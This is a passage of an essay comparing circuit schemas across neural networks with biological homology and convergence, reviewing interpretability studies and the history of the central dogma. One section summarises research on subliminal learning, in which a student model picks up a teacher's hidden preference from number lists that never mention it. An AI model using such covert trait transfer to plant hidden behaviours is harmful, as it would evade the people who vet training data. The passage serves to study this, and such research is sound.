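The assumption was less reliable for a protein called CRY. In flies, CRY detects light and resets the clock. Researchers at first thought it did the same in mammals, but mice lacking both of their versions of CRY lost their rhythm in constant darkness, when there was no light to detect. In mammals, CRY is part of the clock itself, where it seems to have replaced TIM as PER's main partner. A different light-sensitive protein, melanopsin, helps reset the mammalian clock. What TIM does in mammals was still unsettled when Bechtel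 wrote.

Inheritance therefore preserved the parts better than their functions. It would have been wrong to infer that CRY resets the mouse's clock because it resets the fly's. But Bechtel points out that such mistakes are useful because they lead researchers to ask what now performs the part's old function and what happened to the part it replaced.

The use of model organisms depends on the same assumption. Darden notes that molecular biologists study bacteria and viruses as models of mechanisms with very wide scope, such as DNA replication. Other mechanisms can differ even between close relatives. The Transmitter's *Systems and circuit neuroscience need an evolutionary perspective* describes a midbrain circuit that regulates escape from threats in a deer mouse species that lives in dense vegetation, but not in one that lives on open dunes and tends to freeze instead.

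### Separate solutions to the same problem

Bats and dolphins evolved echolocation independently. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, examine how cases like this bear on the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's claim that evolution would turn out very differently if it ran again. Many people take convergence as evidence against his claim, since a solution that keeps appearing may be one of the few that work.

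*Convergence as Evidence* (Currie 2013) analyses a more specific inference, in which biologists project a trait together with its environment from one lineage onto another. For instance, if bats echolocate because they hunt in the dark, dolphins might echolocate because the water is murky.

Natural selection can only modify what a lineage already has. *The Role of Analogy in Adaptive Explanation* argues that this limits selection so much that biologists can't simply transfer an explanation from one lineage to another. It suggests comparing closely related lineages, whose development is more alike, and combining the analogy with other evidence. However, it is harder to show that close relatives didn't inherit a shared trait from a common ancestor.

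Homologous mechanisms can also share more detail than convergent ones, because descent can preserve features that don't affect how the mechanism works. Keeping time doesn't require PER's particular amino acid sequence, so the resemblance between the fly and mouse versions is a sign of common ancestry. Convergent mechanisms should share only what the problem and the available materials require. Bats and dolphins, for example, both have to make sounds and interpret the echoes, but they don't have to make the sounds in the same way.

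For a circuit schema, the arbitrary details include the heads' numbers. A network fine-tuned from GPT-2 small may well use head 5.5 as an induction head, as GPT-2 small does. But if a network is trained from new random weights, head 5.5 is no more likely to become an induction head than any other head in that layer, because all the heads in a layer start out equivalent. At most, one would expect the network to have some induction head.

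### What networks inherit

Fine-tuning is the closest thing neural networks have to biological descent. Engineers take a trained network and train it further on new data, so the new network starts with all of the original's weights. Two networks trained separately from the same random starting weights are also related, but their common ancestor was untrained.

Distillation, in which engineers train a "student" network to imitate a "teacher" network's outputs, is harder to classify. If the student starts from its own random weights, it learns the teacher's behaviour but inherits none of its components, so any circuit they share would have arisen by convergence under unusually similar pressure. If the student and teacher started from the same finished model, they may also share circuits through descent.

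Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested inheritance in Llama-7B, a language model from Meta. They gave it descriptions of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in box F", and asked it to complete "Box F contains the". In Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. They then ran exactly the same heads in three fine-tuned versions, replacing the other heads' activity with averages:

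| Model | Further training | Whole model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Circuit's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with users | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a small correction to the weights | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | The same arithmetic, changing the weights directly | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found larger circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the parent's circuit. The groups of heads also kept their roles of finding the right box's position in the text and passing it on. Inserting activity from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B improved its performance. This probably wouldn't work unless parent and child encoded positions in much the same way, which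 is the kind of arbitrary detail that descent preserves.

Connections between components seem to change more than the components themselves. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports that, on three mathematical tasks, fine-tuning changed a circuit's connections two to three times as much as its components. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) found that models kept many of their highest-ranked connections after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests. It cautions that this overlap alone doesn't show that the circuits work the same way.

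A fine-tuned network may not keep the original network's circuits. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) compares the 300 highest-ranked connections in circuits for "us versus them" bias before and after fine-tuning meant to reduce the bias. In GPT-2 small, each of three circuits kept 98% of these connections. In a Llama-3 model, the circuit for favouring one's own group kept none of them, although a circuit for both sides of the bias kept 84%.

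Prakash and colleagues may have found a different result because they fine-tuned on conversations and arithmetic, which didn't directly target the boxes task. A fine-tuned model may inherit a circuit less reliably when the new training targets the circuit's own behaviour. But GPT-2 small kept its connections under such training and still became less biased, so a surviving circuit doesn't guarantee that the behaviour survives. Running the parent's circuit inside the fine-tuned Llama-3 would show more clearly whether the mechanism has gone or only the ranking has changed.

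### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that one model can acquire a related model's preference from data that doesn't mention it. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone. According to EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, a news report on the study's publication in *Nature* in April 2026, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student came from the same model.

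In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction. This shift makes the teacher favour the animal and also slightly changes which numbers it picks, in a way specific to that model. A student that learns to reproduce the numbers acquires a similar shift. If the student has the same base model as the teacher, the shift makes it favour the animal too.

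In another model, the shift for the same animal has different side effects on numbers. Blank and colleagues added such shifts to OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and measured how well it predicted lists written by Alibaba's Qwen under the same preferences. The shifts made OLMo's predictions worse, whereas Qwen's own shifts improved Qwen's.

The link between numbers and animals seems to be an accident of training. Long and Paulo changed models' favourite animals without a teacher, by training them on random numbers with selected ones left out (*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, 2026). The numbers that worked best varied between models, even those trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. These results are preliminary, but they fit the idea that arbitrary details pass from parent to child and don't arise again in separate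 training.

A shared base isn't enough, though. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that in the open models they tested, the effect depended on LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a limited correction to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions before the question. With Qwen's default instructions in both training and testing, a student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers. When those instructions were removed for testing, the figure was about 13%, close to the original model's 9%.

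Subliminal learning is therefore good evidence that related models share quirks, but it does little to show that any particular circuit survives fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues tested a circuit directly, so their experiment is more relevant to that question.

### Universality as convergence

In 2020, Chris Olah and several co-authors proposed universality for features as well as circuits. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Olah compared universality with convergent evolution. In both cases, an optimization process independently arrives at the same result several times.

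Olah cautioned that the familiar examples of convergent evolution are abilities, such as flight or echolocation, while universality concerns what is inside the network. Two networks that form the same feature are more like two species that evolve the same internal chemical, and two that form the same circuit are more like two species in which the same mutation occurred independently. He described the essay as a rough note that he might not stand by.

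Given Olah's caveat, the claim that circuits are universal is stronger than the claim that features are. Even features can differ in detail between networks. Every vision network he had studied contained neurons that detect a border between fine and coarse texture, but some of the largest networks seemed to divide this detection among more specialized neurons. A schema could reasonably include the general kind of detector without specifying how many versions a network has.

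Frank (2024), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, gives a reason to doubt that convergence extends to the wiring. The internal connections of the reservoir networks he discusses are random and never change. Researchers fit only a simple formula that takes the network's state as input, yet this is often enough to predict a complicated signal. Frank concludes that low-level connections may be only weakly related to what a circuit does, and that natural selection may often be too weak to make them orderly. If training leaves similar freedom, separately trained networks could learn the same function with quite different connections.

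### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a broader claim about convergence, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become larger and more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. The proposed reason, summarized in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), is that images and text reflect the same reality, so better models of either should approach the same description of it.

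Much of the evidence comes from scores that measure how similarly two networks represent the same items. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some of these scores rise with network size even when there is no real similarity. Wider networks describe each item with more numbers, which increases chance agreement. Researchers also usually report only the highest-scoring pair of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs that could score high by chance. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

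To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle which item in one network corresponds to which in the other, repeat the whole comparison many times, and find the score *c* that chance rarely exceeds. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

(observed − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

or 0 if the observed score is below *c*. Suppose two small networks score 0.25 with *c* = 0.14, and two large ones score 0.30 with *c* = 0.20. The large pair looks more alike, but the corrected scores are 0.128 and 0.125.

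After this correction, most of the convergence on measures of overall similarity disappeared. The networks still agreed on which items were close together, but not on how far apart they were. Researchers measure agreement about near neighbours by listing each item's *k* nearest neighbours in both networks and calculating how much the lists overlap. With 1,001 items and lists of ten, chance alone would give an overlap of about 1%.

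You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Their local measure depended on which items are related, while their global measures also depended on distances or other numerical values. You, Jang and colleagues therefore built a global measure that does not compare distances. For each model, they connected all the items with the shortest possible network of links, then counted the links that two models shared. Convergence remained after the correction on this measure too, but weakened when they also required the distances to match.

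*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar patterns of activity don't establish that two networks represent the same thing, and that larger networks offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. It suggests that a better version of the hypothesis may need to account for how networks use their representations in tasks.

This objection seems right about circuits. Two networks could both place "apple" near "pear" but compute this in different ways. The evidence gives some reason to expect similar features in separately trained networks, less reason to expect the same strengths or thresholds, and little reason to expect the same circuits. Model stitching, which feeds the output of one network's early layers into another's later layers, comes closer to testing function. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes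 it as a rigorous test of whether two networks' representations are interchangeable.

### Shared data and architecture

Networks with different random starting weights usually still share an architecture, a training method and a dataset. If they all develop the same circuit, the task may require it, but the architecture may also make it easy to learn, or the data may contain a shortcut. In modular addition, for example, four architectures learned the same task, but only one formed a torus.

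Biologists face a similar problem with lineages that evolved a trait separately but had already inherited the same developmental processes. The distinction between shared ancestry and independent origin is even less clear for commercial language models. Companies train their models separately, but most use transformers and much of the same public text. The models are therefore far from independent tests of what modeling language requires, even though they have no common ancestor.

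A match between networks therefore shows less the more the networks have in common. If researchers change only the random seed, they learn what that architecture and dataset tend to produce. To argue that the task requires a circuit, they have to vary the architecture and data as well. A circuit that disappears when they do may still be worth describing, but the description applies to fewer networks.

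### How many independent cases

Suppose researchers write a schema and then find the circuit in nine out of nine new networks, all trained from different random seeds. Let *f* be the proportion of such networks that lack the circuit. The probability of nine successes in a row is

(1 − *f*)⁹

With *f* = 0.28, this is about 0.05. If more than about 28% of these networks lacked the circuit, nine successes would happen less than 5% of the time, so researchers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than that. In general, the upper limit after *n* successes and no failures is

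1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

It takes 29 successes to bring the limit to 10%, and 59 to bring it to 5%. The network used to write the schema doesn't count as a test, since the schema was bound to fit it. If that network was one of the nine, only eight tests remain and the limit rises to 31%.

Nine fine-tuned versions of one parent provide much less evidence about networks in general. If the parent has the circuit, its children probably have it too. A common correction for related cases gives the effective number as

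*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between cases. If *ρ* is 0.9, nine children count as about 1.1 independent cases, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 93%. (The correction is only approximate here, and nobody knows the right value of *ρ*.) Three children from each of three separately trained parents would be better, since even if siblings always matched, they would count as three cases, with a limit of 63%.

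The nine children do provide good evidence on the narrower question of how often fine-tuning this parent destroys the circuit. If researchers chose the fine-tuning runs independently, the upper limit on that rate is again 28%.

All these limits assume that the tested networks represent those the schema is supposed to cover. Tests on nine small networks with different seeds don't put a limit on failures in large ones. Neuroscientists face a similar question about species. According to The Transmitter, nobody knows which species, or how many, they must study before calling a circuit's function general.

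### Stating a schema's scope

Before testing a schema on new networks, researchers can state its expected scope as follows:

1. Specify the networks it should cover, including their architecture, size and training data, and whether they must already show the behaviour.
2. List what those networks share with the original one, such as weights, architecture, data or only the task.
3. Say whether the expectation rests on descent, convergence or both. For descent, say whether later training targeted the circuit's behaviour. For convergence, explain why the task favours this mechanism over the alternatives that the architecture allows.
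4. Include only as much detail as that reason supports. Descent can justify naming particular heads, while convergence usually justifies only roles and their order.
5. Count the independent cases, leaving out the original network, and give the upper limit on the failure rate.
6. Say what result would count as a failure, and whether it would make the scope narrower or the schema wrong.

For the boxes circuit, using only Prakash and colleagues' four networks, the result might look like this:

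| Networks covered | Reason | Expected detail | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on unrelated tasks | Descent | Mostly the same heads in the same roles, perhaps with additions | Three successes, two with the same training data, so the limit is 63% at best |
| Llama-7B trained again from new random weights | Convergence, with the same architecture and data | The four roles, filled by any suitable heads | No independent cases |
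| Other transformers that can do the task | Convergence, with a similar architecture | Some components find the right box's position and use it to retrieve the object | No independent cases |

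## Testing whether a schema holds across networks

Sharing a head number is no evidence that two heads in separately trained networks correspond, so Trott asks what else could make two circuits "the same". Researchers have to specify which features of the circuits should match before they can test for a match.

### Five ways for circuits to match

Neurophysiologists have a similar problem, because the circuits they study vary between animals. They still compare cells by the genes the cells express, what they seem to do, when they are active and what they connect to. Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" for networks in the same spirit:

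| Axis | What should match | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Both networks have heads that attend to the preceding token |
| Developmental | When it forms in training | These heads form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Where it is, by layer number or relative depth | They are about halfway through the layers |
| Relational | How it interacts with other components | Induction heads in a later layer use what they write |
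| Configurational | Its region or shape in the space of weights or activations | Their weights lie in the same region |

Trott thinks only the functional match is strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. The induction schema also requires a relational match, because its later heads have to use the records that the earlier heads write. It doesn't specify when the heads form or how deep they are in the network, so differences in timing or depth wouldn't count against it. Matches in timing or depth are still useful, since they make it less likely that the resemblance is accidental.

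### Previous-token heads in 36 networks

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on Pythia, using nine random seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All 36 networks had the same training data. Trott ran each one on ten English stories at 16 points in its training, most of them in the first 1,000 steps. For a sentence of *n* tokens, a head's score was its average share of attention to the preceding token:

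*R* = [*A*(2, 1) + *A*(3, 2) + … + *A*(*n*, *n* − 1)] / (*n* − 1)

In a four-token sentence, for example, shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a score of 0.8.

The highest score in each network rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The average correlation between the curves of two networks was 0.99 when they were the same size and 0.95 when they were different sizes. In larger networks, the score started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

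These correlations are a little less impressive than they look, because any two curves that stay low and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. The measurements are also too far apart to place the rise more precisely than between 512 and 2,000 steps. Still, timing was much more consistent than position. In the smallest Pythia, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and the only consistent pattern across model sizes was a weak tendency towards the middle layers.

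Trott measured where the heads attend but not what happens to the information they collect. A head could attend to the preceding token without the network using that information for any prediction. The study therefore shows that a candidate for one role in the induction schema forms reliably in Pythia, but not that it fills the role.

### Individuals or populations

Trott argues that interpretability researchers do seem to want general claims about networks. This is a reply to the possible objection that their field is "idiographic", meaning that it only describes individual networks. Trott adds that their work would be much more tractable if circuits recurred, because otherwise they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these didn't change every year.

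A related objection is that automated tools could soon analyse every new network from scratch. Trott answers that researchers would still need a vocabulary for comparing the results. He adds that being able to say what makes two networks alike is a sign of progress.

The first reply shows that general claims would be useful, but not that they are available. A better reply may be that even someone who cares about only one model usually wants the findings to still hold after its next round of training, which already requires generalizing from one model instance to another.

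### The extrapolator's circle

Suppose a researcher wants to use GPT-2's indirect object circuit to predict what disabling certain heads in Pythia will do. The prediction assumes that Pythia works the same way, and the obvious way to check is to disable those heads, which would make the prediction unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this circularity the extrapolator's circle.

Steel proposes comparing only the stages where the two cases are likely to differ. Late stages are especially informative, because an earlier difference that matters to the outcome should show up in them. For example, suppose an induction head in a new network attends to the right token, and stops when researchers erase the record of the preceding token stored there. They can conclude that something earlier in the network wrote that record, without knowing which head it was.

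The remedy depends on knowing where networks are likely to differ, which has to be learned from earlier comparisons, so it is weakest for a new kind of network. Backup components also make testing harder, because a late stage can look normal even when the network has reached it by another route.

A test of the indirect object schema in a new transformer could go like this:

1. Measure how often the network prefers the right name and by how much. If it can't do the task, it can't test the schema.
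2. Look for candidate heads in every layer by what they do, ignoring their numbers.
3. Start with the last stage. Replace the signals that reach the candidate Name Movers with signals indicating that the other name is the repeated one. If the schema holds, the heads should switch names.
4. Check the stages that have varied in other networks, such as how the network detects the repetition and whether any heads lower a name's score.
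5. Ablate each group of heads alone and together with likely backups, and compare the damage with that from random heads in the same layers.
6. If one stage fails, trace that stage from scratch and keep the rest of the schema for now.

### Function and organization

Three studies from 2024 suggest that a schema's roles and their order often carry over from one network to another, even when the parts that fill those roles differ.

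Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on each of four simple tasks.

Individual heads changed their behaviour during training. In the model with 160 million parameters, head 4.6 started acting as a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model could still identify indirect objects.

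To find out whether the mechanism had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out the circuit at the end of training and measured the importance of each of its links at earlier checkpoints:

importance = (effect of ablating the heads in the link) / (effect of ablating everything that could feed the same later heads)

If ablating the S-Inhibition heads' signals to the Name Movers lowers the logit difference by 1.5, and ablating all earlier signals to the Name Movers lowers it by 2, the link scores 75%. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They did not shift dramatically when heads swapped, and they were high in the larger models too.

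Some details of the circuit did vary. The 160-million-parameter model had no Duplicate Token heads in its circuit, while the larger ones did. Pythia's copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a name that has already appeared, helped with the task by lowering the score of the wrong name, whereas similar heads in GPT-2 lower the score of the right one. A schema that included only "some heads lower the score of a name" would fit both networks but wouldn't predict whether disabling those heads helps or hurts.

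All of these models belong to one family, so the study mainly tests the effects of training time and model size. The other two studies each changed something more basic.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, compared GPT-2 small with a model of the same architecture trained only on Chinese, using translated versions of the indirect object sentences. Path patching showed much the same sequence of roles in both models. The Chinese model had no Negative Name Movers, but it did have a copy suppression head that took its input directly from the Duplicate Token heads. It preferred the right name 84.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for GPT-2.

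BLOOM, a multilingual model, used nearly the same heads for the task in English and Chinese. The correlation between how often each head was active in the two languages was 0.72. Between the English task and an unrelated English task it was 0.48, so a good part of the overlap probably comes from heads that are active on almost any task. On a task about the past tense, another model, Qwen2, used much the same circuit in both languages, but it needed its MLPs to mark the tense only in English, since Chinese verbs don't change form. A schema covering both languages could make that stage optional.

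*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compares Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which was trained on the same data but has a different architecture. Mamba has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a state that it updates at every token.

They first trained sparse autoencoders on both models and looked for the Mamba feature that best matched each Pythia feature over a million tokens. The best matches had an average correlation of 0.74. The average was 0.76 between two Pythia models with different seeds, and 0.81 between two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did, although the closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark.

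Mamba can also complete the pattern A B … A. Wang, Ge and colleagues patched its components and found that the running state in layer 17 carries most of the necessary information. A filter over neighbouring tokens combines A and B and adds them to the state at the token *after* B, whereas a transformer records A at B's own position. The researchers call this difference "off by one" and don't know why it arises.

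The induction schema as written for GPT-2 therefore does not hold for Mamba. A more abstract version, in which the network stores A together with B and retrieves B when A returns, fits both but is less helpful for deciding where to intervene. The evidence for it is also uneven, because the patching experiments trace how Mamba stores the pair in more detail than how it retrieves B, and nobody measured the similarity of the two circuits numerically.

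These last two studies are more informative about convergence than another set of Pythia seeds would be, but each covers only one new network and a different circuit. By the earlier calculation, a single success only rules out failure rates above 95%.

### Components and their positions

Even if heads don't correspond by number, a circuit in a small model might still show researchers which components matter in a larger one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried this with Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models. Their method works as follows:

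1. Give every head and MLP in the small model a score for its importance to a task.
2. Multiply the list of scores by a matrix *W*, which produces a predicted score for each component of the large model.
3. Run the large model with a mixture of normal and corrupted activity, keeping more of the normal activity in components with high predicted scores.
4. Adjust *W* until the output is close to normal, with a penalty for keeping too many components.

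They judged the predicted circuits by faithfulness, averaged over circuits of different sizes. The table below shows their best results for multiple-choice questions. The last column is (trained − untrained) / (direct − untrained), calculated here from the rounded scores.

| Small → large model | Untrained *W* | Trained *W* | Direct search of the large model | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
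| Llama-3, 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

Shao and colleagues report higher recovery for the harder pairs, such as 28% for the first Qwen pair, because they divide the trained score by the direct score without subtracting the untrained score. An untrained matrix would score 23% on that measure.

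The first row is also less impressive than it seems, because the direct search did poorly on the 3B model. On subtraction, the search scored 0.25, no better than an untrained matrix. Matching or beating it therefore doesn't show that the predicted circuit is good.

The small model's circuit carries some information, since shuffling its scores lowered the result for multiple-choice questions in the first pair from 0.48 to 0.27. But a simple rule that matched components by type and relative depth scored 0.25 on all six tasks, so rough position alone did not help. Training *W* requires repeated interventions on the large model, so the method reduces the work of studying a new network but does not avoid the extrapolator's circle. The best argument for the method is that *W* often worked on a task left out of its training.

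Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, found an even clearer difference in position between two separately trained code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The study covers 58 constructs in Python and 57 in Rust. For a construct like the "for" loop, Wilam identified the neurons that were active in every prompt containing a real loop, then removed those that were also active when the word "for" appeared only in a comment, a name or quoted text. If 200 neurons respond to loops and 150 of them also respond to the bare word, 50 remain, a share of 0.25.

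Largely the same constructs had high shares in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the shares peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and around layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek, so an experiment that targeted one model's peak layer would miss the peak in the other.

Wilam concludes that the task determines which constructs get dedicated circuits and the model determines where those circuits are. But the two models might agree simply because they received the same prompts. Wilam finds that the share depends on how ambiguous the keyword is, so an ambiguous keyword could lower the share in both models whatever their circuits were like. The "circuits" are sets of neurons with no connections specified. Wilam tested their causal role only in Qwen on Python, where four of the seven reported constructs passed clearly, two passed narrowly and one failed.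 The study is good evidence that the circuits' positions differ between models, but weaker evidence that their mechanisms match.

### Causal role

An attention head can have the attention pattern that a schema predicts without performing the function that the schema assigns to it. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for such cases in three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, replaced their output with its average, and in most cases compared the damage with the damage from doing the same to ten random sets of heads in the same layers.

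On the indirect object task, the models' accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points (with the average for random heads in brackets, where Xu gives it):

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name Mover pattern | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| S-Inhibition pattern | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |

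In Pythia, ablating the top five heads with the Name Mover attention pattern did no harm, and Xu concludes that they merely read an answer that earlier layers had already computed. One head with this pattern attended about 20 times as much to the right name as to the repeated one, so anyone who looked only at attention would have called it a Name Mover.

The experiment doesn't establish this, though it may be true. The same test would have made GPT-2's Name Movers look unimportant, because backup heads take over for them. Xu also found that ablating the S-Inhibition heads alone lowered Pythia's performance by 33 points, while ablating the Name Mover heads as well lowered it by 53 and made the model prefer the repeated name on average. The Name Mover heads therefore seem to contribute something, at least when the S-Inhibition heads are missing.

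This may also explain why Tigges and colleagues found that Name Movers were important in Pythia models of similar size. They counted a head only if ablating it hurt performance, and they included copy suppression heads in the same step, whereas Xu chose heads by attention alone.

The top two rows are better evidence of a different mechanism. Pythia 1B depends heavily on previous-token heads but hardly at all on induction heads, which use the previous-token heads' output in GPT-2, so that information probably takes another route in Pythia. Ablating the previous-token heads probably didn't just damage the model in general, because it didn't change Pythia's accuracy on a task about comparing years.

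The choice of measure can also create a false difference between models. In OLMoE, ablating the S-Inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Measured by logit difference, heads with this pattern matter in all three models, so that part of the schema has more support than the table suggests.

Across this task and three others, Xu reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model relied most on the same kind of head to a comparable degree. That claim depends heavily on what counts as comparable. When the task was to recall which city a person lives in, both OLMo and OLMoE depended most on previous-token heads, losing 32 and 38 points without them. Xu also tested only one network of each kind, and so can't tell whether the differences come from the architecture, the data or the random seed. Xu's GPT-2 small prefers the right name on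 only 57% of prompts, while two other studies found over 99% with very similar sentences. The set-up probably differs in some way, and the exact figures call for some caution until someone finds out how.

The city task also gives the clearest example of a misleading attention pattern. Each prompt gives the cities where two people live, and the model has to name the city of one of them. Xu picked the five heads in Pythia that seemed to attend most selectively to the right city. Ablating all five raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, and ablating any one of them also raised it. Four of the five were mainly "attention sinks", heads that give most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text, and they apparently interfered with the answer.

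Xu excluded attention sinks and chose five other heads in Pythia. Ablating these heads lowered accuracy by 16 points, as expected if they help with the task. The same selection rule failed in OLMo, where most heads are attention sinks and several of those sinks contributed to the task. Ablating the five heads it selected there had almost no effect.

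## How three biological schemas became general theory

Some of biology's most successful schemas failed in particular cases, and biologists kept them in revised form. Machamer and colleagues describe the theories of molecular biology as sets of mechanism schemas, mainly for DNA replication, protein synthesis and gene regulation. The central dogma is a schema for protein synthesis, and the operon is one for gene regulation. A third schema, chemiosmosis, comes from biochemistry and explains how cells make most of their ATP. Scientists proposed all three between 1957 and 1961, before they had much evidence of how widely each applied.

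### The central dogma

Francis Crick presented the central dogma in a London lecture in September 1957 and published it the following year. It holds that cells never transfer sequence information out of a protein to DNA, RNA or another protein. By sequence information, Crick meant the order of the units in a chain, such as the bases in DNA or the amino acids in a protein. Cobb (2017), in *60 years ago, Francis Crick changed the logic of biology*, notes that Crick called the direct evidence negligible.

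Crick had no single well-studied case to start from. In *Central Dogma of Molecular Biology* (1970), he recalls relying on fragmentary results and on optimism that the basic processes were much the same in all living things. To make the problem manageable, he assumed that a protein chain folds itself into the shape it needs to work, so he could ignore shape and consider only sequence. Textbooks listed a mixed collection of amino acids, so he treated some as later modifications and assumed that the rest formed a universal set of twenty.

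This left three kinds of molecule and nine possible transfers of sequence, including transfers between molecules of the same kind. James Watson's 1965 textbook popularized a simpler version, DNA → RNA → protein. The last two columns below show which transfers would be exceptions to each version, if we read Watson's as the only route from genes to proteins.

| Transfer | Crick in 1958 | Crick in 1970 | Exception to Watson's version? | Exception to Crick's? |
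|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA → DNA, DNA → RNA, RNA → protein | Some evidence | General: all cells can do it, with minor exceptions | No | No |
| RNA → RNA | Some evidence, from RNA viruses | Special: known only in some virus-infected cells | Yes | No |
| RNA → DNA | Possible, no evidence | Special: known only in some virus-infected cells | Yes | No |
| DNA → protein | Possible, no evidence | Special: known only in a cell-free system with an antibiotic | Yes | No |
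| Protein → protein, RNA or DNA | Ruled out | Still ruled out | Yes | Yes |

Crick ruled out the transfers in the last row because translating RNA into protein takes complex machinery that probably couldn't run backwards. A cell would need separate machinery for the reverse, and nobody had found any trace of it.

In 1970, Howard Temin and David Baltimore reported discovering reverse transcriptase, and *Nature* published an editorial called "Central dogma reversed". Crick replied that he had never claimed that cells couldn't copy RNA into DNA. His notes from 1956 support him, since they include a diagram with a dotted arrow from RNA to DNA. But he hadn't published the diagram, and he admitted he chose to say nothing about such transfers in 1958, so the editorial's mistake was understandable.

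The two versions also make different kinds of claim. Watson's describes a series of stages, so it is a mechanism schema in Machamer and colleagues' sense. An exception such as a retrovirus narrows its scope but leaves it true of nearly all protein synthesis. Crick's version is a prohibition, so a single exception would do much more damage. He wrote that one type of modern cell that could transfer sequence information out of protein would shake the foundations of molecular biology, whereas biologists could accommodate a cell with RNA genes fairly easily. He also stressed that his version doesn't specify the machinery, the rates or the errors, and that it applies only to present-day organisms, not to the origin of life.

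The prohibition also led to a prediction about RNA viruses. When one multiplies in a cell, the new viral RNA can't get its sequence from protein, so the cell must copy the viral RNA into either RNA or DNA.

Crick himself named one possible problem for the central dogma, the sheep disease scrapie. Biologists later found that a misfolded protein called a prion transmits diseases of this kind by making other proteins misfold in the same way. Asimov Press' *Francis Crick Was Misunderstood* explains that this leaves the central dogma intact, because the prion passes on its shape and not its sequence. Crick's claim was only about sequence, which is why it survived but also why it doesn't help explain how prion diseases spread.

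### The operon

François Jacob and Jacques Monod, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, started from two cases. The bacterium *E. coli* makes most of its enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is available. The phage lambda, a virus that infects *E. coli*, can lie dormant in the bacterium's DNA with most of the viral genes switched off.

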